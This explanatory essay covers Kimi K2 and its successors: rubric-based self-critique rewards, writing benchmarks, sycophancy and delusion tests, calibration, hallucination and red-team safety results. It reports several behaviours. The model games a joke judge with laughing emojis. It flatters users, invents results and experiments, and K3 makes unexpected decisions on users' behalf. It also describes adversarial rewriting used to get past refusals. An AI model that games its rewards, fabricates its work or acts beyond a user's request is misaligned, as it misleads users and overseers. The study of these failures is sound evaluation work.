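Moonshot kept the self-critique idea for K2.5 and used it more widely. According to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the model still earns rewards from fixed rules on tasks with checkable solutions. Generative reward models add finer judgments, both for chat and for agents that write code, search, or produce documents and other artifacts. Their criteria include helpfulness, the right amount of detail and the look of the finished product. This combination suits partly checkable work such as a web page, which can pass every test and still be ugly. Moonshot makes reward hacking harder by using several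 alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the model can't adapt to the quirks of one.

Moonshot also changed the formula for updating the model, which in K2 uses the probability of a whole response. K2.5's formula works token by token and ignores the reward for any token whose probability has moved too far since the model wrote it. The drift is made worse by slight differences between the probabilities computed by the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Moonshot found the new formula essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

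Models trained under rigid token budgets often couldn't use extra tokens when a hard problem required them. Moonshot therefore alternated between training periods with a budget and periods without one. In a test on K2 Thinking, this cut response length by 25 to 30% with almost no loss in performance.

Moonshot doesn't explain in its K3 announcement how it rewards open-ended work. It does warn that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, because its training particularly emphasized long, difficult tasks.

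## Did judging its own answers make K2 a better writer and adviser, and at what cost?

K2 did unusually well at creative writing in the tests of July 2025. The Kimi Team credit the self-critique rubric reward with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but they report no scores from before and after. Moonshot also hasn't published an ablation that leaves the reward out, so how much it contributed is unknown.

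### The writing scores and who awarded them

The Kimi Team published the first four results below. Outside testers produced the last three, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected in a review titled *Kimi K2*.

| Test | K2's result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | Won 85.0% (next best: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72.8%) | A language model |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | Won 54.5% (best: Claude Opus 4, 59.7%) | A language model |
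| Moonshot's private test in Chinese | Against ChatGPT-4o, won 65.4%, tied 17.6%, lost 17.0% | Not stated |
| LMSYS Arena, 17 July | Fifth overall, first among open models | People, with more than 3,000 votes |
| EQ-Bench 3, emotional intelligence | First | A language model |
| EQ-Bench's creative writing test | First | A language model |
| Lech Mazur's short-story test | First | Seven language models |

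K2 led in creative writing on Arena-Hard, scoring 12 points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash and almost 26 more than DeepSeek-V3. It came second on the hard prompts, although the Kimi Team call both results state of the art.

Language models gave most of these scores, which is a problem for evaluating this method. During RL, K2 learned to write what a language model with a rubric preferred. A different language model, often with its own rubric, then graded the result. If both judges overrate ornate metaphors, K2 gets a higher score for using them. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) write in *LitBench* that it is unclear how reliably off-the-shelf models judge creative writing. They collected more than 46,000 pairs of stories from Reddit to train and test better judges.

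In Mazur's test, according to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model writes 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Every story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. The graders answer 16 questions about each story, including how well it integrates the elements. The test therefore rewards models that meet many requirements gracefully, and Mazur praised K2 for that. But Mazur also found that its characters often existed to serve the theme, that its endings were too neat, and that the stories felt like "artful answers to a prompt". A model could plausibly pick up these habits from rubrics, though many models without K2's training also write tidy endings.

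The LMSYS Arena result is the best evidence that K2 also appealed to people. Visitors there send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. But the votes cover all kinds of requests and came from K2's first week.

Moonshot's Chinese test used real users' requests, which the company kept private. The Kimi Team say this eliminates the risk of overfitting. It keeps the requests out of the training data, but it wouldn't help if the test's judge favored the same kinds of answers as K2's critic. K2's narrowest win was over DeepSeek-V3, which it beat in 59.6% of comparisons and lost to in 16.9%.

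### Rubrics, missing training or novelty?

Drew Breunig's *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* credits the rubrics for K2's writing. DeepSeek had not used model-based judging to train R1 because of reward hacking. Breunig argues that Moonshot avoided this problem by using a few tightly defined rules, which left K2 less to exploit. In his view, the rules didn't have to cover everything that makes writing good, because a rough but consistent standard was better than none.

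This is a reasonable account of the published rubrics, but K2's critic also used an unknown number of unpublished ones. Of the published rubrics, only the bans on opening compliments and self-praise are tightly defined. "Appropriate engagement" leaves a lot to the critic's interpretation. A short list of rubrics can also leave things out.

An outside developer ran into such a gap when training K2 to write jokes. A separate model scored each joke on seven rubrics, such as whether it used specific names and stuck to one premise. Within a few hundred steps, K2 was ending every sentence with laughing emojis because the judge scored those jokes higher. The developer added an eighth rubric that gave an automatic zero for laugh signals, hedging or commentary on the joke. The experiment did not measure whether the final jokes were funnier, but it shows that K2 could find a loophole in several fairly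 specific rules.

Mowshowitz guessed that K2's style came less from the data Moonshot used than from the data or training it left out. He also suspected that much of the appeal was novelty, because readers had grown tired of the habits American models share and hadn't yet learned to recognise K2's. One user made a similar point by comparing K2's prose to Chinese fantasy novels in English, which seem very fresh until the second or third.

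Mowshowitz almost certainly wrote this before the technical report appeared, because the review treats K2 as a few days old and links to the release post, the weights and the code, but not to a report. Mowshowitz was therefore guessing without having seen the rubrics, and had not yet used K2 directly.

Novelty could explain users' enthusiasm and some of the Arena votes, but it explains the model-graded scores poorly, because the grader reads each story without any memory of earlier ones. Shared taste among language models could explain the model-graded scores but not the human votes. The simplest explanation for both is that K2 was a better writer than most of its rivals. Other users' observations fit this. One measured an unusually varied vocabulary, after correcting for length, and another noticed that K2 used specific names and places where most models stay vague.

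The cause is still unclear, because K2's pre-training text, its SFT examples and the high sampling temperature early in RL could all have affected its vocabulary and style. None of the published rubrics lists a wide vocabulary or the use of specific names as a criterion.

### Flattery, agreement and delusion

The rubrics more clearly target sycophancy, but that word covers several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests three of them separately: dropping a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. K2's published rubrics mainly address the last, by penalising compliments and flattery.

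Much of K2's reputation for honesty comes from Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), which tested how models respond to delusional users. Hua had the model Grok-4 play nine users whose delusions got worse over 12 messages. One was a data analyst who saw patterns in prime numbers, came to believe they predicted the future, and planned to sell the family house to fund the research. Grok-4 also graded the responses of eleven models on how strongly they pushed back (0 to 2) and how far they confirmed the delusions (0 to 4), as well as on nine criteria that another model had drawn from a therapy manual.

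Hua found that K2 didn't entertain the delusions at all and rejected them more firmly than any other model. DeepSeek-V3 was by far the worst. But the manual doesn't recommend firm rejection. Therapists generally ask about the distress behind a delusion and avoid arguing with its content, so K2's high score for pushback doesn't make it a good counsellor. Hua described the work as a small ten-day project and made no general claims about the models.

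Spiral-Bench, by Sam Paech, tests similar behaviour in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. K2 itself plays a trusting, easily influenced user, and GPT-5 grades the conversations. On a safety scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored highest with 87, while the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. A user's review on the forum LessWrong, *Kimi K2 personal review, part 1*, reports that K2 came fifth overall and had the lowest sycophancy score.

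Claude Sonnet 4 did well in Hua's test and badly on Spiral-Bench, and Hua suspected that the simulated users' personas explained the difference. K2 did well on both, so its resistance probably doesn't depend on one kind of user.

The LessWrong reviewer concluded that Moonshot had "actually defeated sycophancy". A commenter disagreed, writing that Moonshot had made a lot of progress but that K2 still got too excited. In a follow-up, the reviewer used a prompt in the voice of a fictional liberal woman from San Francisco, who described her values and asked K2 to choose between bigger and smaller government. K2 chose bigger government because it suited her values, and when questioned, it said it would give a libertarian rancher the opposite answer. The reviewer admired this as "an honest mirror", but the second test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which uses the same kind of prompt, would count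 K2's first answer as sycophantic.

The early users Mowshowitz quoted didn't agree either. One reported "extremely high sycophancy" in the first 90 minutes, while another liked that K2 flattered less. A third found it too stubborn to accept a correction to its mathematics.

The ban on compliments didn't directly train K2 to resist users' delusions. A response to the data analyst could obey both published bans and still help with the prediction scheme, for example by saying, "The next step is to test the pattern on market data." A response that began "That's a beautiful idea" and then explained why the idea is wrong would break the ban on compliments. The third core rubric calls for a neutral, task-focused tone, which may discourage a model from joining in the user's excitement, but it doesn't require the critic to check whether the user's beliefs are true.

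Readers of Hua's post suggested two other causes. One credited K2's limited use of human feedback and its reliance on verifiable rewards. This is plausible because human raters tend to reward agreement, but K2's critic started from preference datasets, and Moonshot's staff wrote some of its rubrics. Nobody outside the company knows how much human feedback K2 received. Another reader suggested that training the critic on checkable tasks was the cause. If that training taught the critic to recognise bad reasoning in general, it might also penalise a response that endorses a prime-number prophecy. That would be a success for the method, but this explanation, like the rest of the closed loop, assumes that judgement learned on checkable tasks transfers to other tasks, which hasn't been tested.

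A less flattering possibility is that the rubrics trained K2 to sound certain. A model trained to give short, definite answers will plainly say "no" to someone with a delusion, but it may be just as definite when answering a hard question.

K2's resistance to confirming delusions seems to have persisted in at least one later version. *AI-induced psychosis*, a student project at Harvard by Chung, Liu and colleagues, repeated Hua's test with K2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it replies. Grok-3 played the users and GPT-4o graded. K2 Thinking confirmed delusions less than GPT-5, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 did, although all four sometimes confirmed them. K2 Thinking was trained differently from the original K2, so this result adds little evidence about what caused the resistance.

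All three delusion tests rely on simulated users and automated graders, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) raises the concern that researchers seldom check such graders against human judgments of sycophancy. Results can also depend on how testers reach the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations with two versions of ChatGPT and found large differences between the chat interface that people use and the programming interface that testers use. They didn't test Kimi, but the LessWrong reviewer noticed that Moonshot's website cut off some political answers that K2 gave freely through other services.

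### Confidence where caution is due

In an appendix to *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team say they expect K2 to overstate its certainty at times. The rubrics ban hedging, and they favour a single decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation, even if the question is ambiguous or subjective. The team don't measure how often K2 is overconfident, but say future versions may deal with uncertainty more carefully.

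Suppose a user asks whether to repair or replace a ten-year-old boiler, but doesn't say what is wrong with it. A heating engineer would ask about the fault first, because a worn valve is much cheaper to fix than a cracked heat exchanger. "Replace it" is clearer than a question about the fault and gives the user the single answer they asked for. A critic that follows the core rubrics closely could easily score it higher, even though the user may spend thousands unnecessarily.

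One outside measurement fits the team's warning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) asked models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and compared their confidence with their accuracy. A model listed as Kimi-K2, a name that covered several versions by December 2025, got 67.1% right. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.298). The mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.347. It would have done better by answering "40%" every time, because 40% of the events happened and that answer would have given an error of $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$.

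But every model in the test was overconfident. Calibration errors ranged from 0.120 to 0.395, with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting doing worst. K2's error was within the range of models that weren't trained with Moonshot's rubrics, so we can't conclude from this result that the rubrics made K2 overconfident.

### Faithful to documents, careless with facts

Overconfidence does the most harm when the confident statement is false, and early users caught K2 making things up. One user quoted by Mowshowitz asked it to run an algorithm and found that it had invented the results. K2 wrongly told a reader of the review that North Dakota borders Nebraska. It described to the LessWrong reviewer an experiment it had supposedly done "with a colleague", and it made many small errors in configuration files. The problem eased when the reviewer lowered the sampling temperature to 0.6. Even in Hua's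 test, where K2 did well, it supported its advice with things that software testers had supposedly told it.

These reports don't necessarily contradict K2's high scores for faithfulness, because those tests measure whether a response sticks to the text the model has been given, whereas K2 has to recall North Dakota's borders from memory. Moonshot's faithfulness judge also rewarded sticking to the given text. K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, the highest in the Kimi Team's table, and its hallucination rate was only 1.1% on a test of summaries and 7.4% on a test of answers drawn from retrieved documents.

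SimpleQA tests memory with short factual questions and no documents. K2 answered 31.0% correctly, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4.1, 27.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 22.8% for Claude Opus 4. That was good for an open model in July 2025. The Kimi Team don't say how many of the other 69% K2 declined to answer and how many it got wrong, a difference that is important to users. A model that guesses at everything can score higher than a more careful one.

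Mowshowitz reports that K2 did badly on Mazur's hallucination test, a result that is harder to reconcile with its faithfulness scores. The test also supplies documents, but some of its questions can't be answered from them. K2 may have learned to use a text accurately without learning to say when the text has no answer. A rubric that discourages admissions of doubt wouldn't help it learn that, though the rubric may not be the cause of the bad result.

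### Resistance to harmful requests

The Kimi Team also compared K2's safety with that of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They used Promptfoo, a program that generates adversarial prompts, and had people review the results. When the program kept rewriting requests for harmful content to get past the model's refusals, K2 passed 92.2% of the tests and the others passed between 66.7% and 74.5%. In privacy tests using the same technique, K2 had the lowest pass rate of the four, 76.7%, while DeepSeek-V3 passed every test. Each combination of topic and attack had only three to six prompts, so many of the percentages are based on a few dozen cases.

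The Kimi Team tested only the finished model, so the results provide no evidence about the self-critique reward.

More recent independent safety tests have covered Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined honesty, persuasion and resistance to attacks, among other things. It tested the model on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and a content filter on, and the downloadable version on another company's servers, with both off. The comparison is useful because the model is open-weight, so Moonshot can't make other hosts keep its filter.

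CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tested K3's ability to attack software. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at such tasks in June 2026. The score measures what K3 can do for an attacker, and is little evidence of how readily it would refuse.
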